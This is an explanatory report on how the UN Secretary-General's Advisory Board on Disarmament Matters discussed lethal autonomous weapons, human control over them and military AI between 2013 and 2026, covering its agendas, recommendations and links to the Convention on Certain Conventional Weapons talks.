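# The UN Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters and lethal autonomous weapons

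## What the Advisory Board is and when it discussed autonomous weapons

The Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters is a group of about fifteen diplomats, academics and former officials who advise the UN Secretary-General on arms control and disarmament. It dates from 1978, when the General Assembly held its first special session on disarmament, and it works under a mandate the Assembly gave it on 1 December 1999. In 2013 the Board recommended that governments discuss autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. It has returned to the subject several times since, at intervals of some years.

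Kim (2017), in an account for the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), gives the Board three functions:

- It advises the Secretary-General on arms limitation and disarmament, including on studies and research under UN auspices.
- It serves as the Board of Trustees of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), a research body in Geneva.
- It advises the Secretary-General on the UN Disarmament Information Programme, which is a public-education effort.

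The members make decisions only as trustees of UNIDIR, when they adopt its programme of work and budget. In all other matters they advise. The Board does not negotiate treaties, and no government has to follow its recommendations.

### How the Board works

The Board meets twice a year for three days, once in New York and once in Geneva. The Secretary-General sets the topics, though members have some influence on them. Emerging technologies reached the agenda in 2013, after several members had asked over a number of sessions for subjects other than the usual nuclear and conventional ones. By mid-2013, the Board had suggested more work on emerging technologies and a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as topics for 2014. The 2014 agenda included emerging technologies, but verification replaced the treaty review.

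Members prepare for the discussion by writing short "food-for-thought" papers. In 2013 they also formed a subgroup on emerging technologies, led by the Swiss ambassador Fred Tanner, that worked between the two sessions. Outsiders give briefings. In 2013 Nils Melzer of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy spoke on the legal implications of drones and autonomous weapons. Other speakers that year included Kathleen Lawand of the International Committee of the Red Cross and Maya Brehm, a consultant with the British organisation Article 36. Brehm returned in July 2014 to speak for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations seeking a ban. In the text of that briefing, Article 36's *Presentation to the UN Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2014), the Campaign thanked the Board for hearing it "again". The recorded speakers for those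 two years include no arms manufacturers or members of armed forces.

After the sessions, the chair submits recommendations to the Secretary-General, according to UNODA's *Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters concludes its 61st session* (2014). The Secretary-General then issues a report to the General Assembly. The most important of these reports for autonomous weapons is the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2013). The reports for other years have the same title.

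The Board's reports mix remarks by one unnamed member, the views of "some members", and points that "the Board" noted or agreed. Only the lettered paragraphs at the end of a topic are recommendations. In the United Nations report for 2015, for example, some members thought that the campaign on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons might have reached its limit, and others answered that 159 countries supported it. The report does not name the members on either side, and neither view is the Board's position. The reports record who wrote the food-for-thought papers but do not reproduce them. Vladimir Yermakov, a Russian foreign ministry official, wrote one of the four papers on emerging technologies in 2014, but the report does not give his argument.

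### Who sits on it

The Secretary-General appoints the members to serve in a personal capacity, so they speak for themselves and not for their governments. The Board took up new technologies in 2013 partly because this made it seem the right place in the UN system to exchange views on them.

Some members are nonetheless serving officials. The 2013 list has fifteen members besides the director of UNIDIR, who sits ex officio. The officials included Yermakov; Anita Friedt, a senior official in the US State Department's arms control bureau; Wu Haitao, China's ambassador for disarmament affairs; and Choi Sung-joo of the South Korean foreign ministry. Others held posts at the League of Arab States and in the European Union's delegation in Washington. The board also had academics, such as the Pakistani science professor Pervez Hoodbhoy, and think-tank researchers. Desmond Bowen, a retired British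 defence official, chaired it.

Friedt's agreement to a sentence did not commit the United States to it. But serving officials seldom endorse wording that their own ministries find intolerable, so the Board's agreed language probably stayed within what the American, Russian and Chinese governments could tolerate, though the reports do not discuss this.

The mix of members changes as appointments end. By 2015 the list included Vladimir Orlov, director of the Moscow think tank PIR Center, but no longer Yermakov. UNODA's *Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) lists the members in June 2026, including Federica Mogherini, formerly the European Union's foreign policy chief; Marc Perrin de Brichambaut, a former judge of the International Criminal Court; and Karim Haggag, who directs the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

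### What its advice can and cannot do

The Board's recommendations take effect only if someone else acts on them, as the Secretary-General sometimes does. In March 2014, then Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon told the members that he had used their 2013 advice in a message to the states that were to discuss autonomous weapons.

At other times the Board's recommendations have no effect, even where it has the most authority. For years the trustees asked the UN to pay more of UNIDIR's staff costs from its regular budget. In 2015 they warned that the institute could not survive past the end of the year unless its finances were fixed, and they regretted that the UN Secretariat had still not answered a funding proposal from August 2013.

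António Guterres, Ban's successor, wanted to bring the Board closer to the negotiations. PIR Center's *UN Secretary-General will strengthen the strategic role of his Advisory Board* (2018) quotes his Agenda for Disarmament of that year, in which he suggested that the Board could play a more active part in negotiations and decision-making by using its mandate to propose studies. This would let members put material before negotiators but would not make them negotiators themselves.

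### Autonomous weapons and the talks between states

States have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. UN documents usually speak of "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and in 2013 the Board had in mind systems that can search for, identify, select and attack targets without human control. A typical armed drone is different because an operator steers it remotely and decides when it fires. The Board's early discussions, which began with drones, repeatedly mixed the two subjects.

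The negotiating forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty of 1980 on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its rules on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, are in separate protocols, so states can add a new weapon without rewriting the whole. Stop Killer Robots, as the campaign for a ban now calls itself, recorded that the parties agreed by consensus in November 2013 to start discussing lethal autonomous weapons there, and that the first meeting of experts was set for 13 to 16 May 2014. (The United Nations report for 2014 puts the first discussions in March, which is a slip. March was the month of the Board's own session.)

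Since November 2017 the talks have taken place in a Group of Governmental Experts. The Group is made up of states, whose delegations speak for their governments, and it works by consensus, so a single objection can hold it up. According to a 2025 report by the United Nations Secretary-General, the parties to the Convention decided in 2023 to continue the Group's work. Any protocol on autonomous weapons under the Convention would have to come out of this process, in which the Board has no part.

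### The agendas from 2013 to 2026

The table below shows the topics on the Board's agenda each year. The items for 2017 and 2018 come from UNODA's meeting page and its *Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters (2018)*, not from the reports themselves. The topic for 2022 comes from the United Nations report for 2023, which closed a two-year programme. For 2021, UNODA's list of documents confirms a report number but gives no agenda, and for 2020 even the number is unconfirmed. Those two rows are blank because evidence is missing. The Board continued to meet, as its sessions are numbered consecutively and the numbering leaves room for four sessions in 2020 and 2021.

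| Year | Report | Agenda items | Autonomous weapons or military AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | A/68/206 | Nuclear-weapon-free zones; emerging technologies | Yes, under emerging technologies |
| 2014 | A/69/208 | Emerging technologies; verification | Yes, under emerging technologies |
| 2015 | A/70/186 | Arms control in managing conflict; non-state actors; humanitarian consequences of nuclear use | No |
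| 2016 | A/71/176 | Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Middle East; development and arms control; weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and terrorism | No |
| 2017 | A/72/185 | Terrorist cyberattacks on nuclear facilities and biosecurity; artificial intelligence; disarmament education | Yes, AI as an item of its own |
| 2018 | A/73/259 | Strategic priorities for the Secretary-General; developments in science and technology | Unconfirmed; the second item could include them |
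| 2019 | A/74/247 | Civilian harm in armed conflict; arms control and strategic competition | No item; AI in passing |
| 2020 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| 2021 | A/76/183 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| 2022 | A/77/263 (interim) | Global military spending | No item |
| 2023 | A/78/287 | Global military spending | No item; AI in passing |
| 2024 | A/79/240 | Science and technology foresight, first year | Yes, within the study |
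| 2025 | A/80/240 | Science and technology foresight, second year | Yes, within the study |
| 2026 | A/81/257 (interim) | Confidence-building measures, first year | Yes, within the wider topic |

### Why the subject dropped out after 2014

None of the Board's six agenda items in 2015 and 2016 was about autonomous weapons. The Board came closest to the subject in a discussion of sustainable development. According to the United Nations report for 2016, it held that the military use of emerging technologies "should be limited", but it did not mention autonomous weapons there.

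Governments remained interested in the meantime. Stop Killer Robots' *Outreach at the UN in New York* (2017) counted the states that raised fully autonomous weapons each autumn in the General Assembly's committee on disarmament. The number fell from 35 in 2013 to 23 in 2014, then rose to 32 in 2015 and 36 in 2016, the two years when the Board had nothing on the subject.

The most likely explanation is that the Convention had taken over the matter. In 2014 the members noted that the states there had accepted their recommendation, and they wanted those talks to continue. That year they also discussed cybersecurity, which another group of governmental experts was already studying. They agreed that the Board should avoid duplicating others' work but remain free to look at aspects nobody had covered. The Board may have applied the same rule to autonomous weapons, but this is an inference, because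 it stated the rule only for cybersecurity and none of the reports from 2014 to 2016 gives a reason for leaving autonomous weapons out.

There is also some evidence against it. In July 2014, two months after the first expert meeting under the Convention, members discussed possible topics for the following year. One was "emerging conventional weapons and their impact on international security", which would have covered autonomous weapons. At least some members, then, did not think the Convention's work prevented them from taking up the subject.

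Other business may have kept autonomous weapons off the agenda. The 2015 agenda reflected the fighting in Ukraine and the rise of jihadist groups, and the 2016 agenda followed the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2015 review conference, which failed to agree on a final document. The trustees were also dealing with UNIDIR's finances. With six days of sessions a year, these demands alone could explain the topic's absence, but it is unclear from the reports which explanation is right.

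### The return of the subject, and the position in 2026

In January 2017 the Board returned to the subject under a broader title, the impact of artificial intelligence on international security. According to PIR Center (2017), Orlov, who took part in that session, thought new technologies were moving from the periphery to the centre of the Secretary-General's attention. Guterres had taken office that month, but members had already listed the impact of emerging technologies among possible future topics in mid-2016.

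The timing weakens a strict version of the duplication argument, because the Board returned to the subject in 2017, just as the Convention's Group of Governmental Experts was beginning work. A looser version is still plausible, because the Group deals with weapons, while AI in security generally is a broader subject. The Board may have seen that broader subject as one of the aspects that others had left open.

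The years after 2018 look different from the first lapse, at least where the agenda is known, because AI came up in discussions of other topics. In the United Nations report for 2019, members wanted disarmament and arms control efforts to take full account of AI, cyberspace and outer space. The same report's recommendation on armed drones concerns export controls, not autonomy. In a 2023 discussion of spending, the military pursuit of AI and other technologies raised concern about "arms-race-like dynamics".

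The Board then worked only on science and technology for two years. The United Nations report for 2024 covers the first half of a foresight exercise on risks and opportunities for international security, and the report for 2025 covers the second half, with 2045, the UN's centenary, as its horizon.

The Board's current programme, for 2026 and 2027, is about confidence-building measures. States that distrust each other use these measures, such as notifications, exchanges of information and crisis hotlines, to try to avoid a war by mistake. The Board discussed military AI as part of this topic. According to the United Nations report for 2026, it thought that the rapid military use of AI, cyber capabilities and autonomous systems without adequate guardrails created new risks of miscalculation and escalation. It listed measures that might help, including common testing standards, regular dialogues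 between states, and support for countries with less technical capacity.

The Board acknowledged that it had not worked out whether such measures should address safety risks, security risks or both, or which actors they should apply to. It also worried about a two-tier system in which technically advanced states could carry out measures that others could not. The 2026 report is interim, and the full recommendations are due in June 2027.

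## Early prohibition, existing law or further study: the debates of 2013 and 2014

When the Board discussed emerging technologies in New York from 27 February to 1 March 2013, its members talked mostly about armed drones. According to the United Nations report for 2013, they had "considerable difficulties in focusing on any particular aspect" of the subject. Some found the topic too broad and asked for guidance. Members disagreed about whether to discuss the drones already in use or the autonomous ones that might follow, and about whether unmanned aircraft really differed from manned ones.

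The United States was carrying out drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen at the time, which probably explains much of this discussion. One view was that the problem was states' use of drones against other states and people on foreign territory, and that drones themselves were not an arms control problem. Others worried that drones had made it easier to start offensive operations, or that armed groups would get them. Some members wanted a UN study of the humanitarian side of armed drones, while others were wary of involving the Board in human rights.

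### Why the Board separated drones from autonomous weapons

By the Geneva session of 26 to 28 June, the members were treating existing armed drones, which have a human operator, as a separate issue. They agreed that these drones are "not inherently indiscriminate". People objected to how states operated them rather than to their design. If an operator can use a weapon lawfully, whoever orders or carries out an unlawful strike is at fault, and the remedy is to apply existing law.

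With a fully autonomous weapon, the fault might lie in the machine. A weapon that cannot tell a civilian from a fighter will be unlawful in a populated area, no matter how conscientious its commander is. The Board therefore noted that problems with the design of future fully autonomous weapons "could require disarmament action", meaning limits on the weapon itself. It also noted the ethical question of whether a robot should decide if a person lives or dies, which would remain even if the machine followed the law perfectly.

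The line between use and design is less clear than this suggests. Maya Brehm, who spoke for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots on the last day of the session, told the members that some weapons in service could already attack in a fully autonomous mode, but that states had so far chosen to keep a person involved. The campaign also feared that drones could later be made able to decide for themselves, according to the text of her briefing, published by Article 36. In both cases, the same hardware could fall on either side of the Board's line, depending on its software or settings. The Board's report does not address this problem.

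### The views on what to do

One opinion from the first session was that states should try to prohibit a technology that nobody had yet developed for military purposes, rather than merely stop it spreading. Some members cited the bans on blinding laser weapons and on placing weapons in outer space as good examples. The argument is strong because non-proliferation leaves a weapon with the states that already have it and tries to keep it from the rest, whereas an early ban treats every state alike and doesn't require any army to give up something it has come to rely on. In June, Brehm made the historical case for early bans, noting that states banned exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995 before there were many victims, but acted on landmines and cluster munitions only after widespread use had caused humanitarian crises.

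The precedents are weaker than they look, however. The protocol on blinding lasers bans a weapon with one easily described purpose, to blind people permanently. Autonomy, by contrast, "exists on a continuum", as Sweden told the Convention's first meeting on the subject, according to Boulanin and Grip in *Humanitarian arms control*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty keeps only weapons of mass destruction out of orbit, and in June 2013 the Board itself listed efforts to prevent the placement of arms in space as a possible topic for the next year.

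This opinion is also easy to overstate. It concerned emerging technologies in general, and the Board's report does not attribute it to anyone. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Advising the UN Secretary-General*, an account of the March 2014 session, quotes the sentence without its opening words, "An opinion was expressed that", so it reads like the view of the whole Board.

The idea of acting early came up again in June, in a milder form. The Board's report for 2013 includes an unattributed remark that the international community had a "rare opportunity and responsibility to react preventively, if necessary". Angela Kane, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, had said much the same to the Human Rights Council a month earlier, in a statement that Brehm quoted to the Board's members.

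The case for relying on existing law is also unattributed. The argument was that the basic principles and existing rules of humanitarian law had dealt adequately with new challenges in recent years. The duties to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid disproportionate harm do not depend on any particular technology, so they apply to a commander who launches an autonomous weapon just as they do to one who orders an artillery strike. They already apply, without years of negotiation. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to check that new weapons are lawful, and a weapon that could not be used lawfully should fail that review.

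The weak point is that each state reviews its own weapons. When Brehm returned in July 2014, she told the Board that reviews had not been a strong barrier to weapons that later caused unacceptable harm, and that relying on them implied that developing autonomous weapons was acceptable. In that briefing, which Article 36 also published, she complained of a lack of transparency about how states carry out reviews. The United States has never ratified the Protocol, although it reviews weapons under its own rules. Even the passage in the Board's report that defends existing law says that emerging technologies might raise "completely new challenges", and that an extensive discussion of them was therefore important.

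That concession leads to the position the Board adopted as a body, which was to study the matter first. In June 2013 the members agreed that they needed a clear understanding of what "emerging technologies" were. They then agreed that those with military uses should be studied comprehensively "as soon as possible", to clarify the threats and identify the action needed. The report also stresses the need for a forum where governments could talk. States can hardly regulate something they cannot describe, and a hasty definition might cover established missile defences while missing the systems that people fear. A study also had a political advantage, because members who favoured a ban and members who trusted existing law could both support it without settling their disagreement.

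Further study could delay action. Several members pointed out that the technology was developing extremely fast while the law evolved slowly, and they concluded that political decisions had to guide the technology. The Board called for prompt action for the same reason, but it set no deadline for the study or the talks that were to follow.

No Board member is on record as arguing that autonomous weapons might be better than soldiers at sparing civilians. Boulanin and Grip report that the Czech Republic argued along these lines at the Convention's meeting in May 2014. The Board did acknowledge that emerging technologies had potential military utility, but it meant particularly for verification and arms control.

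### What the outside speakers argued

The Board's report does not summarise what Nils Melzer and Kathleen Lawand of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued in June 2013. Melzer's subject was the law on drones and autonomous weapons, two categories that the Board distinguished. He may have influenced that distinction, though there is no direct evidence of this.

The best guide to Lawand's view is what her organisation, the ICRC, told the parties to the Convention five months later. Gandenberger (2013) reported in *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots*, written for the monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, that the ICRC thought it unclear whether autonomous weapons could ever be used lawfully, given how little human control they involved. The ICRC was more doubtful than the Board had been in its passage on how well humanitarian law had coped.

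In her briefing of 28 June 2013, which survives in full, Brehm argued that applying humanitarian law takes human judgement about context and intentions, which a machine could not mimic. She warned that if an autonomous weapon killed unlawfully, it might be impossible to hold the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer responsible. She also warned that one state's decision to deploy such weapons could push others to do the same, and that complex algorithms might interact in ways that started or escalated a conflict. Her main objection was that it would be morally wrong to let machines decide to kill a human being. She asked for national moratoria as a first step towards a comprehensive ban.

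She also suggested taking the matter to the Convention, as several states had already proposed during the Human Rights Council's debate in May. She thought the General Assembly could also call for a UN study, since such studies had built momentum in the past. The Board recommended both a study and talks in a forum such as the Convention. But a subgroup of members had been preparing the Board's debate for months, so it may not have taken either idea from her.

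In March 2014 the Board heard from Mark Gubrud, a physicist, and Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Gubrud spent almost three hours with the members on 5 March, warning of arms races and proliferation. He based the case for a ban on the principles of human control, responsibility, dignity and sovereignty. Two days later, Asaro told them that new international law should ban the weapons and that a wait-and-see approach would let states develop and field unsafe systems. Brehm followed in July, asking governments for a more formal mandate under the Convention, four weeks of talks a year instead of four days, and continued work in the Human Rights Council.

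The United Nations report for 2014 describes Gubrud as an independent expert and identifies Asaro by his university post. Both belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a founding member of the campaign. All the outside speakers known to have addressed the Board on autonomous weapons that year therefore came from the movement for a ban, but the Board did not recommend one. The campaign believed that several Board members supported a ban but did not know whether the others did.

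### The four recommendations of 2013

The Board addressed its 2013 recommendations to the Secretary-General:

- **(a) Take up the issue.** He should approach it from the perspectives of humanitarian law, human rights and disarmament. He should emphasise the "possible inherent dangers" of weapons "whose course of action is determined by machine algorithms", and encourage more transparency. He should also acknowledge what emerging technologies can do for peace and security.
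- **(b) Urge compliance.** He should use his authority to press for respect for humanitarian law, human rights and disarmament commitments.
- **(c) Consider commissioning a comprehensive study.** It would cover technological trends and the legal, ethical and other aspects of increasingly autonomous weapons technology, including limits to its development, proliferation and use. UNIDIR and other research bodies should take part.
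- **(d) Promote talks between governments.** On the basis of the study, he should promote efforts in an existing forum, such as the Convention, or in a new intergovernmental dialogue within the UN. The talks would address the "possible need for disarmament measures" on future fully autonomous systems, and would include industry, researchers and civil society.

The word "inherent" in (a) is significant because the Board had just said that armed drones were not inherently indiscriminate. In (b), the Board follows the existing-law view and requests nothing new. In (c), it recommends only that the Secretary-General "consider" commissioning a study, although in the preceding discussion it had agreed that there should be one as soon as possible.

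The fourth recommendation is the most important, and it is cautious. The Board called for a "consensus-oriented approach" that could result in "a code of conduct, a road map or other tools". It did not name a treaty, but "other tools" could include one, and the preceding discussion describes the Convention as a forum that could also take "legislative action, if necessary". The presence of serving officials on the Board may help explain this caution, but the report does not show which members favoured which wording.

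### The 2014 report: continue, and define first

In 2014 the members wanted the talks under the Convention to continue and emphasised that important first steps, such as definitions, should come before anything further. They also discussed humanitarian and human rights law and saw a need to discuss "potentially unsafe systems". These points appear in the account of the discussion, but none of the four formal recommendations mentions autonomous weapons.

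In the first of those recommendations, the Board asked for a study of armed drones, including transparency about targeted strikes and accountability for strikes outside active battlefields. The second was to extend that study to other emerging technologies, including those in outer space. The third was for international and regional organisations to discuss emerging technologies more actively. The last was for states to remember their responsibility to the wider world when using such technologies, "given the absence of international regulation in that field", and to develop transparency and confidence-building measures. The quoted phrase is hard to reconcile with the confidence in existing law that some had shown in 2013, although it refers to emerging technologies in general.

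Asking for definitions first was reasonable, but it was already disputed by July 2014. At the Convention's meeting in May, France and the United States had thought it too early for a definition because the weapons were not yet in use, while Austria and Germany had wanted to work towards one. UNIDIR suggested that delegations concentrate on the critical functions, such as selecting a target and deciding to use force. Boulanin and Grip, who describe this exchange, add that India was still pointing out the lack of consensus on key terms in November. The Board did not discuss the risk that, if definitions had to come first, any state could hold up a treaty by disputing them.

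The agenda of that meeting, CCW (2014), confirms the May date, and UN Geneva's *United Nations Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Concludes* (2014) calls it the "very first step" by states and others to examine the subject. The Board's 2014 report mistakenly gives March and may have confused the meeting with another, since ICRC's *Expert Meeting* records that the ICRC brought together government experts from 21 states on 26 to 28 March. Experts at the ICRC meeting were divided much as the Board's members had been. According to ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2014), some thought existing law was sufficient, and others wanted an explicit ban or a new legal norm on human control.

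### How much the Board had to do with the talks

On 5 March 2014, Kane thanked the members for their "big impact". She called their proposal for work under the Convention "a good and well-timed idea" and credited them with getting it agreed. Two days later, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon told them he shared their "concerns and conclusions" about autonomous weapons.

In 2013 the Board endorsed an idea that governments had already raised. In April, Christof Heyns, a South African jurist who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, called for a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began. Several states suggested the Convention when the Human Rights Council debated Heyns's report on 30 May. The Board did not meet on the subject again until late June, and its report is dated 26 July.

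The decision was negotiated in Geneva. According to Gandenberger, the French ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, consulted governments informally and proposed a draft mandate on 11 November for a three-day meeting of experts. More than thirty delegations, including those of the United States, China and Israel, spoke in favour of a meeting. India had a phrase added to tie the talks to the purposes of the Convention. Cuba wanted to delete the words "emerging technologies", but Israel and the United States refused, and China then proposed adding "existing" technologies. The parties made neither change and adopted the mandate by consensus on 15 November, with the meeting extended to four days.

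Some delegations drew attention to Heyns's report during these talks, but Gandenberger does not mention the Board. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nations agree to take on killer robots!* (2013) does not mention the Board either. It thanks Simon-Michel for securing the mandate and counts 44 countries that had spoken publicly on the subject since May. The Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, traced the meeting to Heyns's call for a moratorium and to the civil society groups that then pressed the parties to convene it.

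Kane later gave a different account, which does not credit the Board. In the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), she starts with Heyns and recalls raising his report repeatedly with governments, because she thought the matter belonged in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. Sixteen countries there supported action under the Convention, and France then proposed the meeting. Her memory is not perfect, since the report she describes is about armed drones, not Heyns's April report on autonomous robots. But when she spoke of the Board's "big impact" in March 2014, she was thanking its members in person and had reason to be generous, so the remark is weak evidence on its own.

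The Board's one direct channel to the parties was Ban's message to them in November. According to the text of his speech, the United Nations' *Secretary-General Tells Advisory Board on Disarmament It Has Two Pressing Issues*, he had urged the parties to look at all aspects of autonomous weapons. But if he sent the message for the opening of the meeting, which UNODA dates to 14 November, the parties had already had France's draft for three days.

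The Board probably made the decision somewhat easier. Its report gave Kane and Ban a text to cite, from a group that included officials of several major military powers, and it named the forum that states then chose. The talks would very likely have happened anyway. In July 2014 the Board wanted them to continue, and they very likely would have done so without its support. Most delegations that spoke at the Convention's November meeting wanted more discussion, and UNODA records a new mandate for up to five days of talks in April 2015. Russia doubted at the November meeting that continuing was wise, although the Russian official Vladimir Yermakov was on the Board that year.

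### What became of the study

There is no sign that the Secretary-General commissioned the comprehensive study of autonomous weapons. In his March 2014 speech, Ban called the study the most important of the Board's recommendations and added, "I took your advice," but he then described his message to the parties to the Convention rather than a study. The campaign wrote that month that nobody knew whether the study would go ahead now that states had agreed to hold talks.

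The Board had wanted the talks to build on the study. States began the talks without it, and their meeting in May 2014 covered many of the same topics, with sessions on technical, ethical, legal and military questions. This may be why the study lapsed, although no official explanation is on record. In its 2014 report, the Board does not ask what had happened to the study.

The report points instead to a project that UNIDIR launched in 2014, which brought together "non-political experts" to discuss the technology and the legal and ethical questions around it. UNIDIR had already held an event on lethal autonomous robotics in May 2013, before the Board made its recommendation. The project appears to have produced UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a series of papers meant to help states set their own policies. The eighth, from 2018, is a short introduction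 to artificial intelligence for delegates to the Convention and does not propose limits on the weapons. The papers covered some of what the Board had wanted to know, but UNIDIR published them on its own responsibility, and they lacked the standing of a study commissioned by the Secretary-General.

On 12 October 2015, UNODA published the drone study that the Board had requested in 2014 (UNODA, 2015). UNIDIR and the Human Rights Institute at Columbia Law School helped, and officials and experts from ten states took part in a seminar in Geneva before publication. The study's main conclusion was a recommendation for further study.

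## What the Board has said about human control

In June 2013, when the members were trying to agree on what they meant by emerging technologies, they sorted weapons by what the human operator does. The United Nations report for 2013 lists three categories:

- Human-in-the-loop systems are under human control and can independently perform the tasks that people delegate to them. In the usual version of the scheme, such a weapon attacks only when a person orders it to.
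- Human-on-the-loop systems can run the targeting process by themselves, while an operator supervises them in real time and can override their decisions.
- Human-out-of-the-loop systems are the fully autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without human control.

The armed drones of the time, with their remote operators, were in the loop.

If the operator does nothing, an "in-the-loop" weapon holds its fire, while an "on-the-loop" weapon attacks. Control over an on-the-loop weapon therefore depends on whether the operator has time to notice a mistake and step in. The Board may have had doubts about this, because it wrote that such systems "theoretically" remained under supervision, but it did not pursue the point.

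In an invented example, one operator supervises an air-defence system and can veto each attack. A proper check takes ten seconds, so the operator can check six alerts a minute. On a quiet day the system raises two alerts a minute, and the operator can check both. During a mass raid it raises 40 a minute. The operator can still check only six, and the other 34 attacks go ahead unless the operator vetoes them without checking them. The operator is on the loop in both cases, but controls very little of what the system does during the raid.

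In-the-loop weapons have a similar weakness. An operator who must approve 40 attacks a minute will either let most of the targets go or start approving by reflex. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2017) made this kind of complaint to the Convention's Group of Governmental Experts. It objected to "token efforts" to say that a human was somewhere in or on the loop, and wanted the talks to focus on human control of weapons instead of levels of autonomy.

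In its 2013 recommendations, the Board asked for talks on possible disarmament measures for "fully autonomous systems", a phrase that would probably not cover a supervised weapon with an overloaded operator. The recommendations did not repeat the three categories.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013, in a paper on British policy, because it wanted the government to commit to such control over individual attacks. Maya Brehm, a consultant for Article 36, briefed the Board two months later, but the phrase does not appear in the Board's report for that year or in its 2014 passages on autonomous weapons.

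The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude the operator in the mass raid. Article 36 argued that hardly anyone would accept a weapon with no human control, and that a person who presses a button because a computer tells them to, without understanding the situation, isn't in control in any substantial sense. Without the reference to "individual attacks", a general who approved a month-long operation could claim to control every strike the machines made during it.

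By 2017 campaigners were using the phrase "meaningful human control" to define the weapons themselves. That October, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, speaking for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that fully autonomous weapons would select and fire on targets "without meaningful human control" (Wareham 2017, *Statement to the UN General Assembly First Committee*). This definition is wider than the Board's out-of-the-loop category because it also covers weapons that have a human supervisor, if the supervision is only nominal.

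### The 2017 discussion of artificial intelligence

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was one of the speakers when the Board discussed artificial intelligence in Geneva from 25 to 27 January 2017. According to PIR Center, Vladimir Orlov found the talk among the most memorable, and Russell had drawn Elon Musk and hundreds of others in the technology world into a debate on arms control for autonomous weapons. A July 2015 open letter that Russell signed called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

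Kim reports that the Board's members thought AI could be of enormous benefit to international security as well as a threat. In the Board's own statement, they held that international humanitarian law "should prevail at all times", however armed forces used AI in war, and that human rights law should "also be taken into account".

The Board uses stronger language for humanitarian law, which it says must prevail, than for human rights law, which it says should be considered, even though human rights law is often stricter. Under human rights law, for example, police officers may generally kill only to protect life, whereas humanitarian law allows soldiers to attack enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat.

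Neither half of the statement requires a human decision. If a machine could reliably tell civilians from fighters and avoid disproportionate harm, someone could argue that humanitarian law had prevailed without human involvement. Many lawyers would reply that the law places duties on people, and that a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will attack has not carried out those duties. Kim's account does not show whether the members discussed this.

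It also describes an early stage of the discussion. The members were due to discuss AI again in New York from 28 to 30 June and make their recommendations there. The United Nations report for 2017 followed on 21 July.

### How the foresight exercise worked

The Board discussed human control most fully in 2024 and 2025. Secretary-General António Guterres had asked its members to consider advances in science and technology over the next twenty years as a "strategic foresight" exercise. Such exercises explore possible futures, including unlikely ones, to help people prepare for them, not to forecast which will happen.

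UNIDIR and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs compared several methods and chose the "futures wheel". Participants put one trend or event in the middle of a diagram and write its direct effects in a ring around it. They then add two more rings, each showing the effects of the one before, and record good consequences as well as bad ones. An example using some of the Board's own concerns might start with growing reliance on machine data. One direct effect is that operators come to trust the machine's output. They then overlook errors, and nobody feels responsible after a mistaken strike.

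According to the United Nations report for 2024, the members worked on five trends:

- growing reliance on digital technology and data
- the changing role of companies, armed groups and other non-state actors
- the merging of separate technologies
- the spread of technology and the competition for an advantage in it
- the use of technology as a weapon or for other malicious purposes

They discussed how these trends would affect conflict, arms control, development and human rights. In the second year they heard from more specialists, including the international lawyers Nehal Bhuta and Mary Ellen O'Connell, and turned the results into guiding principles and recommendations.

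A futures wheel is good at finding consequences that a committee might otherwise miss, but it doesn't show how likely they are. A chain of three plausible steps can easily be improbable as a whole. When the Board wrote that something "could" or "might" happen to human control, it was recording a possibility that experienced people took seriously, without having measured anything. However, the Board noted in 2024 that armed forces were already developing and deploying systems that use AI to identify targets.

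### 2024: a concept that still needed a definition

In 2013 the Board sorted weapons by whether a human was present. By 2024 its members were more concerned with what the operator could know and do than with where the operator was, and they saw a need to "adequately define the concept and practical implementation of human control".

They also thought the meaning of human control might change as people came to rely on data from machines, which could affect both people's willingness and their "cognitive ability" to assume responsibility. The two problems need different remedies. An analyst who receives more information than anyone could check has lost the ability, and might regain it with a slower system, a clearer display or a second analyst. A better display would not help with an officer who could check the information but is unwilling to take responsibility and prefers to say that the computer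 chose the target, though rules on who answers for a strike might.

The point about data also applies to in-the-loop weapons. A person may give every order to fire and still know only what the software has reported about the target. In the same discussion, the Board warned that "automation bias", the habit of trusting a machine's output too much, could reduce critical thinking and oversight.

The guest speaker that year, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the Board's members that human control alone did not always lead to a good outcome, particularly when an operator was cognitively overloaded, and that more dialogue was needed on how to make control both "meaningful and sufficient". He also thought that large language models, and groups of AI agents working together, could develop unpredictable capabilities that would challenge the traditional chain of command. The Board did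 not formally adopt his views, but its remarks on cognitive ability are close to his.

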